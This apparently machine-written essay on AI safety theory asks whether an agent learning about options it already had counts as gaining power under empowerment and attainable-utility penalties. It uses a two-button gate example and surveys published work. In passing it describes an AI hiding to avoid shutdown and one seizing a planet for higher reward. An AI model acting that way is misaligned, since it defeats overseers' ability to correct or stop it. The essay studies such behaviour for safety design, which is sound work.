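# Whether Learning About One's Own Options Should Count as Gaining Power

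## The question and the two ways of measuring power

In AI safety research, a power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an agent's reward in proportion to a measured change in its power. Power here means, roughly, the ability to bring about whatever the agent might turn out to want. Designers use the penalty to get useful work from a system whose goals may be slightly wrong, without letting it become hard to stop. Any such penalty needs a rule for what counts as a change in power. The rule is easy to apply when an agent seizes a factory or loses an arm, but much harder to apply when only the agent's knowledge changes.

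Suppose a gate is half open and an agent faces two unmarked buttons. One opens the gate and the other shuts it, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and either wiring is equally likely. The first press moves the gate fully open or fully shut and permanently disables both buttons. Before pressing either button, the agent reads a label on the back of the panel that identifies them. The hard question is whether reading the label has made the agent more powerful.

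Yes is a natural answer, because the agent can now choose the outcome, whereas a moment ago it could only gamble on it. No is also a natural answer, because the gate, the buttons and the wiring have not changed, and the press that opens the gate now would have opened it a minute earlier.

### Why anyone would penalize an agent's power

A reward function sets the numerical score that a reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximize. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, the score doesn't account for a vase in its path. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that it may not be feasible to list in advance everything the robot should avoid damaging. They also suggested that a designer might want to keep the agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage, as well as discouraging the damage itself. In their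 example, a robot that cleans should keep its water bucket out of rooms where a spill could ruin delicate electronic equipment, whether or not it plans to use the water there.

A later theorem suggests that the problem extends beyond a few badly chosen goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of an environment as a set of states, actions and chance transitions between states. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a wide range of options available. The theorem covers only optimal policies, and they left its extension to trained, real-world systems to future work. Still, it gives designers a reason to penalize power itself.

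The reason for penalizing gains in ability as well as losses is less obvious. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains it with an example about correction. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would leave it far better able to pursue almost any goal than being off would. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not apply to hiding, while a penalty on changes in either direction would penalize it heavily.

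Not everyone accepts that the agent's own power is the right target. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which explores AI systems that work to increase human power, calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human power grows along with the robot's. The question about the gate is less urgent for a designer who agrees, but anyone who wants to increase people's power must still decide whether telling them things does so. The metric of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) accounts for what people know about the AI agent's actions and what they expect of others.

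### Discovery and acquisition

An agent's world model is its representation of how its actions change the world. Before the agent reads the label, its world model assigns equal probability to the two wirings, and afterwards it assigns all the probability to one of them.

An affordance is something the agent can do in its present situation, whether or not it knows so. The word goes back to the psychologist James Gibson. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv recount in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that he held that animals and people see places in terms of what those places let them perceive and do. If the left button opens the gate, then opening the gate by pressing left is an affordance from the beginning, whether or not the button is labelled.

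Reading the label is a discovery, because the agent learns of an affordance that already existed and the outside world stays the same. Acquisition is a change in the world or in the agent's equipment that creates a new affordance. For example, somebody might give the agent a third, clearly marked button that lifts the gate off its hinges, which the agent could not have done before, however much it read.

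Acquisition causes little trouble for a power penalty, because the measures in use agree that gaining a working third button adds power. They disagree about discovery, in which an agent learns about an option it already had. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that, for an idealized learning agent, power-seeking can arise from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. If that carries over to real systems, a penalty that ignored learning altogether would miss one source of power-seeking.

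### Empowerment

The older of the two measures is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed as the amount of influence an agent has over the world as the agent perceives it. They meant it as something for organisms and robots to seek, and their slogan was that, other things being equal, one should keep one's options open. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment instead of rewarding it.

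The definition comes from information theory. Let A be the agent's action and S what its sensors read afterwards. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, for an observer who does not know what the agent did. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The difference between them is the mutual information:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

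It tells how much of the variation in the reading comes from the choice of action. Empowerment is the largest value this quantity can reach:

E = max I(A; S)

The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the agent might pick its actions, because empowerment concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. An agent therefore loses no empowerment by sitting still. In communication engineering, E is the capacity of a channel from the agent's actions to its sensors.

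In a deterministic world whose state the agent knows, the formula simplifies. Each action leads to exactly one reading, so H(S|A) is zero, and the agent maximizes the remaining term by spreading its choices evenly over the readings it can produce. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, derive that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct readings the agent can reach. On an infinite grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, one move gives log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, and two moves give log₂ 13, about 3.7.

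Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense as well as what it can change. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on their grid and computed empowerment over five moves. For an agent that perceives the box, empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it. It is 5.93 bits everywhere for an agent that cannot perceive the box, although both agents can push it equally well.

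For the gate, the possible actions are the two presses, and the reading is the gate's final position. Before the agent reads the label, either press leaves the gate open with probability 0.5 and shut with probability 0.5. The reading is uncertain by one bit, and knowing which button the agent pressed doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 however the agent mixes its presses, so its empowerment is 0 bits. After the agent reads the label, each press has one certain result, so knowing the press leaves no uncertainty. An even mixture of presses then gives 1 − 0 = 1, and empowerment over one press is 1 bit. With the third button, empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

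These figures depend on whose knowledge enters the calculation. Salge, Glackin and Polani separate an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and the world, from the agent's own approximation, which it computes with its world model. They then distinguish several versions of the measure according to how much the agent knows:

- Context-free empowerment treats the state of the world as unknown and averages over the possibilities before computing the capacity. This is the version that gives 0 bits for the gate.
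- Contextual empowerment computes the capacity separately for each thing the agent might know about the state, and then averages the results. An agent that has read the label knows the wiring, and whichever wiring it is, the capacity is 1 bit.

The result depends on the order of the two steps, and one can show that knowledge never lowers it on average. But an outside observer who already knew the wiring and computed empowerment for the gate's actual state would get 1 bit even before the agent turned the panel over. The rise from 0 to 1 bit comes from computing the channel as it looks to the agent.

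Empowerment also has defects as a measure of danger that don't depend on how one treats discovery. Amodei and colleagues noted that a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. The gate is likewise worth one bit whether it holds back a goat or a reservoir. And if a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is at its maximum even though its impact may be slight. Turner and colleagues objected in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment is inappropriately sensitive to how one encodes the actions. The gate result is similarly sensitive to which actions one counts. If doing nothing is a third action that leaves the gate halfway, the agent has 1 bit before reading the label (it can at least decide whether the gate moves) and about 1.58 bits after. The label still raises empowerment, but by about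 0.58 bits instead of 1.

### Attainable utility and the penalty built on it

The other measure starts from goals. The attainable utility of a goal is the value an agent could expect to achieve if it pursued that goal from now on. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) use the term as another name for optimal value, which is the expected total reward from the present state under the best possible policy (a rule that picks an action in every state). Later rewards count for somewhat less in this total.

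An agent's ability to achieve one goal reveals little about its power, since it might be well placed for that goal and helpless at everything else. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, therefore treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and average optimal value over a distribution of them. (Their final measure also removes the reward for the agent's current state and rescales the remainder, which doesn't affect the gate example.) They report that their measure matches intuition in situations where empowerment does not.

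Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns this idea into a penalty. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue and which serve only to measure what it could attain. In its basic form the reward the agent receives is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here s is the present state, a is the action under consideration, and R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The sum runs over all n auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(s, no-op) is the value it could expect on the same goal if it did nothing now and pursued the goal afterward. Taking the absolute value of the difference penalizes a gain as much as a loss of the same size. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the average change matters relative to the task.

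Suppose the agent has read the label and is about to press the button that opens the gate. There are two auxiliary goals, one worth 1 if the gate ends up open and the other worth 1 if it ends up shut, and later rewards are not discounted. For the first goal, the agent can still get 1 whether it presses now or waits, so the difference is 0. For the second, it can get 0 if it presses now and 1 if it waits, so the difference is 1. The average difference is 0.5, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.5λ for losing the option of a shut gate.

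The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. In SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tried a single goal that nobody had selected by hand. On one task the penalized agent earned 98 per cent of an ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. The researchers conjecture that an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others, so the damage will show up in almost any goal. The conjecture may hold less well outside game worlds, but the results explain why AUP became a serious candidate for a penalty on power.

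A Q-value is an expectation, so it depends on a model of the world. The formula leaves open which model to use, and this matters for the gate. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the formula contains the optimal values for the real environment, but in practice the agent's learned estimates replace them. The two should be close for an agent that has mastered its environment, but they can be far apart for one that has not yet read a label.

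Suppose the two goals are the same, but the agent can press only once and do nothing else. Before it reads the label, it has a 0.5 chance of getting whichever outcome someone chooses for it. After it reads the label, the chance is 1. By this measure, its attainable utility has doubled for both goals.

The other measure computes the same quantity using the best policy in the true environment. If the left button opens the gate, the best policy for an open gate is to press left, and the best policy for a shut gate is to press right. Each scores 1. Both also scored 1 before the agent read the label, because the maximum is taken over all policies, whether or not the agent can tell which one is right. Measured this way, the agent's power is 1 both before and after it reads the label.

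### Three answers

In the gate example, whether discovery counts as a gain in power depends on the knowledge used in the calculation, not on the choice between empowerment and attainable utility. Empowerment stays at 1 bit if one computes it with the true wiring, and attainable utility rises from 0.5 to 1 if one computes it with the agent's beliefs. There are three positions one can take on which knowledge to use.

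One view counts discovery as a gain in power. On this view, an agent's power is what it can reliably bring about given what it knows, so an agent that can only guess which of two buttons opens the gate does not yet have the power to open it. The rises from 0 bits to 1 and from 0.5 to 1 support this view.

Another way to measure power is not to count learning about one's options as a gain. Power then depends on the agent's situation, here the buttons and their wiring, and by reading the label the agent only learns of a power it already had. The best policy in the true environment scores 1 both before and after the agent reads the label, so a penalty for gaining power, measured this way, would not apply.

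The remaining possibility is to compute attainable utility with whatever world model the agent has and penalize any resulting difference. This is close to existing practice. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early proposal for AUP, computes expectations with the agent's own model. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown, which penalizes the difference between expected scores under the agent's beliefs before and after an action.

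If an agent starts out evenly divided between the wirings and does not expect to find a label, this before-and-after comparison gives the same rise from 0.5 to 1 as counting discovery outright. The two positions give different results when the agent starts out wrong. Suppose it is certain that the left button opens the gate, when in fact the left button shuts it. If it wants the gate open, it will press left and fail, so its real chance of success is 0, and reading the label raises that chance to 1. In its own world model, however, the chance is 1 both before and after it reads the label. A penalty computed with that model would be zero, even though the agent's real chance rose by the largest possible amount.

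## The case for counting discovery as a gain in power

People who count discovery as a gain in power focus on what a particular agent can find and use, rather than on its surroundings alone. This depends on both what the agent knows and how well it thinks. If someone would never come across a hidden exit from a building on their own, the exit adds nothing to their power until they learn where it is.

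### The captive and the soldiers

Alex Turner, the lead author of several papers on AUP, gave an example of this view in a short talk in June 2020, published under his online name, TurnTrout. He began with average optimal value, a measure that reading the label does not change, and described a problem with it.

Most people would call a captive about to be shot by a dozen soldiers nearly powerless, yet her average optimal value is probably still high. Turner argued that human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier watching her. The optimal policy for almost any goal would therefore start with those twitches, even though she doesn't know them.

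Turner thought one should either say that the soldiers do reduce her power in some sense, or concede that feeling powerful is wholly subjective. He preferred the first, and proposed measuring how well this agent could achieve various goals instead of how well anyone in its position could. Treat the agent as an algorithm, Alg, that takes a history of observations h and a goal g and produces a policy. Write V_g(π) for the value that policy π would achieve on goal g in the true environment. The two measures are then:

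average optimal value = average over g of max_π V_g(π)

the agent's own average ability = average over g of V_g(Alg(h, g))

Whatever its goal, the captive's algorithm doesn't produce the twitches, so her own average ability is close to zero. In Turner's terms, the policies that would save her are not "cognitively accessible". He added that power still makes sense under this approach even in a universe where everyone has only one course of action, because one can still ask what an algorithm would do if it had a different goal.

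Learning matters on the second measure because the history h is one of the algorithm's inputs. Suppose exactly one of a million possible sequences works and the captive has time to try one. Her chance of escape is one in a million if she guesses and 1 if somebody tells her the right sequence, even though the soldiers and her body are unchanged. For the agent at the gate, the rise was only from 0.5 to 1. The two measures can differ much more when there are more possibilities to search.

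The example also counts against average optimal value for a reason unrelated to discovery. If the captive disables the soldiers and escapes, that measure hardly changes, because the best policy would have got her out anyway. A penalty based on it would barely apply to her escape.

Turner's proposal doesn't count every discovery as a gain. The agent at the gate had a 0.5 chance only because it could press once and do nothing else. If it can look behind the panel first, and would think to do so, its algorithm would read the label and press the correct button for either goal, so its average ability is already 1 before it reads anything. (Rob Miles raised a related puzzle after the talk, about an agent that has thought of a plan to escape its box.) The measure rises when an agent learns something it would not have found by pursuing its goals, such as the whispered sequence.

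Lucky guesses cause a further difficulty. Suppose the agent assumes, with no evidence, that the left button opens the gate, and happens to be right. It would succeed at either goal, so its measured ability in the true environment is 1 even though it knows nothing about the wiring. The measure gives 0.5 only if we average over the wirings the agent cannot rule out. A defender who thinks power must be reliable would want that average, but the proposal doesn't include it.

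### Which policies an agent can find

In the discussion after the talk, Ben Pace objected that a lot depended on the notion of an attainable policy. He didn't have a good sense of how to define which solutions a human could find, and he saw the same difficulty for AI systems. A system might at some point become able to find ways of taking more control, and he didn't know how to measure when those ways had become attainable.

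Turner suggested limiting the algorithm by giving it only a certain amount of history or making it stop searching after a certain time. He conceded that he didn't have clean answers yet.

Both limits leave a choice to whoever does the measuring. If the captive has one second to think, she may be helpless, but with a year and a good knowledge of neuroscience she might work out the twitches herself. Whether a whispered hint increases her power therefore depends partly on how much thinking time the measure allows. The example still works, because even without an exact boundary we can see that she couldn't find the twitches in time. The choice is a bigger problem for a power penalty, because a penalty requires a number and designers would most want to use one on systems whose limits they don't know.

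Daniel Filan raised another practical difficulty. Turner's measure requires an algorithm that accepts different goals, but a trained system that plays Atari games does not obviously take a goal as an input. It may have a goal somewhere in its network but no clear place to insert a new one. Turner replied that separating the goal from the algorithm was a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power. He agreed that anyone trying to implement the measure would need to worry about this problem.

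### Why knowledge raises empowerment on average

Information theory offers a more exact argument for counting discovery, though it covers less than Turner's proposal. Let R be the state of the world, including facts such as how the buttons are wired, and let K be what the agent knows about that state. Write E_free for context-free empowerment, E(K) for the average empowerment of an agent that knows K, and E(R) for the average empowerment of an agent that knows the whole state. Salge and colleagues give the relation between them:

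E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

They credit the result to Capdepuy, who studied empowerment in settings with several agents. They note that it follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages of convex functions, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Fix the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, independently of the state. For those fixed probabilities, mutual information is convex in the channel. This means that if one blends several channels, the blend carries at most the average of the information that each carries separately.
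2. An agent that doesn't know K faces such a blend, because its chance of each reading is an average over the possible values of K. The information it can send through the blend is therefore at most the average, over those values, of what it could send if it knew the value.
3. Now choose the action probabilities that work best for the blend. The blend then carries E_free. An agent that knows the value k can do at least as well by choosing the best probabilities for k, which gives it E(k). Averaging E(k) over the possible values gives E(K), so E_free ≤ E(K).
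4. Repeat the argument inside each value of K. If the agent knows k but not the exact state, it still faces a blend of the states that are consistent with k. Learning the exact state cannot lower its average empowerment, so E(K) ≤ E(R).

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) give a shorter argument for the first inequality in *Keep Your Options Open*. They treat the agent's knowledge as side information available to both the sender and the receiver on a communication channel. Both can ignore this information, so having it never reduces the most they can transmit.

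Suppose a smudged label at the gate identifies the buttons correctly 90 per cent of the time. After reading it, the agent can produce the outcome it chooses with probability 0.9. The middle term is then a capacity of about 0.53 bits, between 0 bits with no label and 1 bit with a clear one.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) illustrate the two extremes with an agent on an infinite grid. The agent can step up, down, left or right, and its sensor then reads its coordinates. If the agent knows where it starts, its four actions lead reliably to four different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it has no idea where it starts, the reading is completely uncertain whichever way it steps, and its context-free empowerment is zero.

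The agent can walk equally well in both cases, but in the second it can't choose which coordinates it will read next. If its sensor instead recorded the direction of its last step, its empowerment would be 2 bits whether or not it knew its position. The grid example therefore supports counting knowledge as power only if power means being able to reach a chosen place, not just make a chosen movement.

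Not all learning increases empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent loses no empowerment by grouping together states in which its actions have the same effects. Learning the colour of the gate would add nothing, whereas learning the wiring adds a full bit. This strengthens the case for counting discovery, because a penalty based on empowerment would not apply to every fact an agent learned.

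Subtracting context-free empowerment from contextual empowerment measures the average contribution of knowledge. Klyubin and colleagues proposed using this difference to judge how well an agent's memory tracks its situation. The agent can estimate both quantities from its own experience alone.

But the theorem concerns what an agent knows, not how well it thinks. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately disregard the agent's actual behaviour, and compare this to removing its controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. Turner's proposal depends on the controller. If the captive knew everything about the soldiers' brains but couldn't work out the right twitches in time, her contextual empowerment would include the twitches, but her own average ability would not. The inequality supports the claim that an agent has more power when it knows more, but not the further claim that it has only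 the power it can work out how to use.

### A panel that may be dead

The inequality also holds only on average. Suppose the agent knows that the left button opens the gate and the right button shuts it, but doesn't know whether the panel has electricity. There is a 50% chance that it doesn't, in which case the gate stays half open whatever the agent presses.

Before the agent checks whether the panel is live, pressing left has a 50% chance of opening the gate, and pressing right has a 50% chance of shutting it. Otherwise the button does nothing. The gate's position reveals which button the agent pressed only if the gate moves, so the capacity is 0.5 bits. After the agent checks, the capacity is 1 bit if the panel is live and 0 bits if it is dead, which averages 0.5 bits. Checking therefore doesn't raise the agent's empowerment on average, and half the time it lowers it.

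Attainable utility computed with the agent's beliefs behaves the same way. Whether the goal is an open gate or a shut one, the agent's chance of success is 0.5 before it checks the power supply and either 1 or 0 afterwards. Checking doesn't help the agent choose between the buttons, because the left button is the correct choice for an open gate whatever the check shows. Reading the label did help, because the agent could then choose a different button for each goal.

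Some published claims are too strong. Salge and colleagues state that having any sensor information about the starting state "can only increase empowerment", which is true on average but not for every observation. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), which relates empowerment to how children and adults learn about causes, claims that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will necessarily increase its empowerment. But an agent that accurately learns that its panel is dead sees its empowerment fall from 0.5 bits to 0.

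If power depends on what an agent knows, bad news about its options should lower its power, just as good news raises it. A defender of counting discovery can accept this, but cannot then claim that all learning is a gain. An agent that finds the panel is live has discovered an affordance, and its empowerment rises from 0.5 bits to 1. If it finds the panel is dead, it learns that there was no such affordance.

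The average also depends on the agent starting with the right probabilities. Suppose half of all panels are dead but the agent is certain that every panel is live. It will calculate its empowerment as 1 bit before checking and 0.5 bits on average after. Learning lowers the calculated figure because the agent started out overconfident.

An agent can also underestimate its power. Salge and colleagues observe that an agent may take part of its environment to be noisy when it has not explored it enough to predict it. An agent that seeks empowerment would then avoid the area, though exploring it might serve the agent better in the long run. They wrote that little was known about the theory of how learning and incomplete models affect empowerment.

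Researchers nevertheless calculate empowerment with models that are still being learned. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) describes an agent that learns which parts of its situation affect which others, and uses that structure to calculate empowerment. The agent then seeks states with high empowerment and uses the data it collects there to improve the structure. Because the calculated value depends on what the agent has learned so far, a discovery in a system like this can change measured power even if the environment hasn't changed.

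### Empowerment and better policies

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, by Hayashi and Takahashi, draws another link between learning and empowerment. It studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. The paper argues that a quantity called variational empowerment rises as Self-AIXI's policy improves.

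Variational empowerment is an approximation. To compute empowerment exactly, one needs to know how likely each action is to have produced a given outcome, which is usually intractable in a large environment. Researchers therefore replace the true probabilities with learned estimates. In simplified form, Hayashi and Takahashi's result is:

variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between the best policy and the agent's policy

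The gap between variational and true empowerment is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. As the agent learns, its policy approaches the best one, and variational empowerment rises towards true empowerment.

Variational empowerment can rise while true empowerment stays the same. In that case the estimate has become more accurate but the agent's influence hasn't grown, so the formula need not mean that learning brings power. In the gate example, if we take the true wiring as given and the agent presses each button half the time, true empowerment is 1 bit throughout. Suppose an estimator tries to infer from the gate's final position which button the agent pressed. Before it has learned the wiring, it can only answer 50–50, so the gap is 1 bit and the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Once it learns the wiring, the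 gap closes and the estimate rises to 1 bit.

Someone who counts discovery can reply that the gap is what matters, because it reflects the difference between what the best policy could do and what this agent would do. This is close to Turner's distinction between average optimal value and the agent's own ability. The interpretation is reasonable, but the theorem does not establish it. Anyone who thinks power depends on the true environment can accept the same formula and measure power by the empowerment term alone.

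The derivation also has a weak point, because it equates the probability that certain actions led to an observed outcome with the probability that a policy would choose those actions. These generally differ, because only the first depends on the outcome. The convergence result describes the limit of endless interaction and assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. The argument is entirely theoretical, and Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments. It gives some reason to expect a link between learning and power in idealized agents, but little evidence about how much power a real system would gain from a particular discovery.

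### What an agent can do next

A simpler argument for counting discovery depends on what a penalty is for. People who oversee an AI system want to know what it can do next. If the gate holds back a reservoir, an agent that doesn't know the wiring can flood the valley only by chance. Once it has read the label, it can do so whenever it chooses. An overseer who learned that the agent had read the label would have good reason to take more care, even though the correct button had been there all along.

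The soldiers are in the same position. They can safely watch a captive who doesn't know the twitches, but they should look away once somebody tells her. If they relied on a measure that gave her the same power before and after she was told, they wouldn't notice when she became dangerous.

This is a strong reason to keep track of what an agent knows, but a weaker reason to penalize the agent for learning it. An overseer could guard the panel or disconnect the buttons without reducing the agent's reward. Discovery changes what overseers need to prepare for, but a penalty may not be the best way to prepare.

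### From human power to the power of AI

Telling someone where the exit is, or which medicine to take, seems to increase their power even if it changes nothing else. If information can empower a human, it can presumably also empower an AI.

The metric in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* is a useful test of this argument. Heitzig and Potham designed it for a robot whose task is to increase human power. They define a person's power as, roughly, how many goals that person can freely choose to reach, given their information, their cognitive abilities and the behaviour of others. For a person h in situation s, the formula is:

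W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

V_h(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g by acting as the robot expects, rather than by following the best possible policy. The exponent ζ sets how strongly the metric favours reliable success over chance, and the suggested value is 2.

A person at the gate who doesn't know the wiring presses at random and achieves each of the two goals with probability 0.5, so their power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1 bit. (The metric can be negative when someone has very little control.) After reading the label, they can achieve either goal with certainty, so their power is log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. With ζ = 1, the figures would be 0 bits and 1 bit, the same as for empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) allows ζ = 1, but the axioms in Heitzig and Potham's later paper,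 *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, require ζ to be greater than 1.

Extra options can also lower a person's power under the metric. People sometimes choose wrongly, and the risk grows with the number of choices. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is higher for people who choose more accurately. If β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six, and twenty options would give the person less power than six, even if every option worked. This fits the view that options matter only to the extent that someone can use them.

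However, knowledge has a more limited role in the formulas than this might suggest. The beliefs in the main equations are about other people and the robot, and the equations don't directly represent ignorance of how a machine is wired. Heitzig and Potham list limited information among the reasons people fall short of their goals, and they treat partially observed worlds separately in a supplement.

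Their own example with buttons is also less clear than the gate. They compare a robot that offers labelled buttons with one that secretly plans how to respond to unlabelled ones, and conclude that the robot will generally label the buttons if it expects the person to use the information well. But the labels are binding commitments, which tell the person what the buttons do and also restrict what the robot may do later. The person's gain is therefore partly discovery and partly a change in the world.

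The metric rewards beliefs for helping people succeed, not for being true, though helpful beliefs often are true. Heitzig and Potham offer only an intuition that the robot would provide useful information and teach people skills. They also warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would make them less successful. For example, if two groups cooperate only because each wrongly expects the other to, telling them the truth could lower their measured power.

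Extending the argument from humans to AI requires the further claim that power itself depends on knowledge, and not only that a helpful robot should be encouraged to share knowledge. Heitzig and Potham made the metric depend on human decision-making partly because they wanted the robot to share information and improve people's thinking. That is a reason to choose a metric that gives a robot good incentives, but a designer who wants to restrain an AI could consistently choose a different metric for the AI's own power.

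Heitzig and Potham apply the idea to the robot when they discuss inadvertent power seeking. They describe a robot that does research and tells a person what it finds. Some of the findings may be ones that only the robot can understand and use, so it gains more power than the person it is trying to help. Both receive the same information, and the difference in power comes from what each can do with it.

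## The case against counting discovery as a gain in power

People who don't count discovery as a gain hold that power is a property of an agent's situation, which includes its body, its tools and how its surroundings respond to its actions. Learning corrects the agent's estimate of its power but doesn't change the power itself. Someone who finds an old savings account in their own name had the money all along. Likewise, the agent at the gate could already open it before reading the label, and the earlier figure of 0 bits reflected its ignorance.

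### The best policy, whether or not the agent knows it

Average optimal value makes this view exact. To define it, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how much time the agent would spend in each state if it followed that policy, with later time counting for less. Write f for such a list of times, F(s) for all the lists that some policy produces from state s, and r for the rewards that a goal assigns to the states. A policy's value for that goal is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over the states, or f·r. Then:

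average optimal value of s = average over goals r of the maximum of f·r, for f in F(s)

The result depends on the agent's state, how actions lead from one state to another, the discounting and the chosen range of goals, but not on the agent's beliefs. If we treat the wiring of the gate as part of the state, the policies behind F(s) already include "press left where left opens the gate, and press right where right opens it", so reading the label adds nothing to F(s).

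A third button does increase the agent's power on this measure. Suppose each goal gives every final position of the gate its own random reward, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). With two buttons, the agent's average optimal value is 2/3, both before and after it reads the label. Adding a third button that lifts the gate off its hinges raises this to 3/4. The measure therefore distinguishes acquiring an option from discovering one, as this view requires.

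### Actual and estimated empowerment

One can likewise distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the approximation it computes with its own world model. In *Empowerment*, Salge and colleagues mostly use actual empowerment, assuming that whoever calculates it knows the objective state of the world.

Actual empowerment still depends on what the agent can sense, but sensing a result afterwards is different from knowing beforehand which action will produce it. The agent at the gate can see where the gate ends up whether or not it has read the label.

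A 2014 experiment by Salge and colleagues shows how far an agent's estimate of its empowerment can differ from the true value. In a deterministic world, an agent with too many possible action sequences to check can estimate its empowerment by trying a random sample and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes it finds. To measure the error, the researchers simulated cases with ten reachable outcomes. They used natural logarithms, so the true value was ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For each sample size, they repeated the sampling 1,000 times and averaged the estimates.

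They also derived a formula for the result. If a random sequence leads to a given outcome with probability p, the chance of having found that outcome after m tries is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Adding these chances gives the expected number of outcomes found, and so:

estimate after m tries ≈ ln(10 − Σ (1 − p)^m)

The sum runs over the ten outcomes. If they are equally likely, p is 0.1 and the expected number found is 10 × (1 − 0.9^m). Five tries find 4.10 outcomes on average, which gives an estimate of 1.41 nats. Twenty tries find 8.78, which gives 2.17. The researchers also tested uneven cases, including one where 91 per cent of sequences lead to the same outcome and 1 per cent lead to each of the other nine. The formula gives these estimates, in nats:

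| Tries | Ten equally likely outcomes | One outcome at 91%, nine at 1% | True empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.37 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 2.17 | 0.97 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.30 |

(The formula runs slightly high, because it takes the logarithm of the average count instead of averaging the logarithms. For five tries with equal outcomes, the exact average is 1.39.)

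The estimate rises in both cases while the agent's options stay the same. If designers penalized the agent for that rise, they would be penalizing it for counting its options more carefully.

Someone who counts discovery could reply that after five tries the agent can deliberately bring about only the four or so outcomes it has found. The researchers also saw a use for the lower figure. A sampled estimate tends to be higher for positions whose outcomes the agent can reach by many different sequences, and the agent is less likely to lose such outcomes when something blocks one route. The figure therefore partly reflects how easily the agent can find its options and keep them. Someone who thinks power requires knowledge can accept the experiment's finding that an estimate can rise while the options stay fixed, and still call the estimate the better measure.

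### An agent that could become more able

In a later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner asked what would happen if an agent maximized a utility function while penalizing itself for becoming more able to maximize it. A commenter asked whether an agent that can become able to do something isn't already able to do it. Turner replied that he was proposing to penalize the agent for gaining power. He contrasted an agent that can get a return of 10 from its current position with one that has taken over the planet and can ensure a return of 100 with high probability.

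Whether the commenter is right depends on how certain and how quick the takeover would be. If it were sure to succeed at once, the best policy would include it, and the agent's optimal value would already be 100. If an attempt instead succeeded one time in twenty and otherwise left the agent with nothing, it would be worth 5, so the best policy would be to skip it and get 10. An agent that tried anyway and succeeded would gain 90. Even a certain takeover would be worth only about 37 at the start if it took 100 steps and each step reduced the value of later rewards by 1 per cent.

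A theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* supports the commenter in a restricted case. Suppose an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty. Turner and colleagues measure power as a rescaled version of average optimal value. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step discounts later rewards by 1 per cent, the agent's power in the two states differs by at most 0.01. An agent next to a crowbar that it can reliably pick up or put down in one step therefore has almost the same power as one holding it.

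If power lies in the agent's situation, and that situation includes whatever the agent could easily get, then easy acquisitions also add very little power. That makes it harder to justify penalizing every acquisition while exempting discovery.

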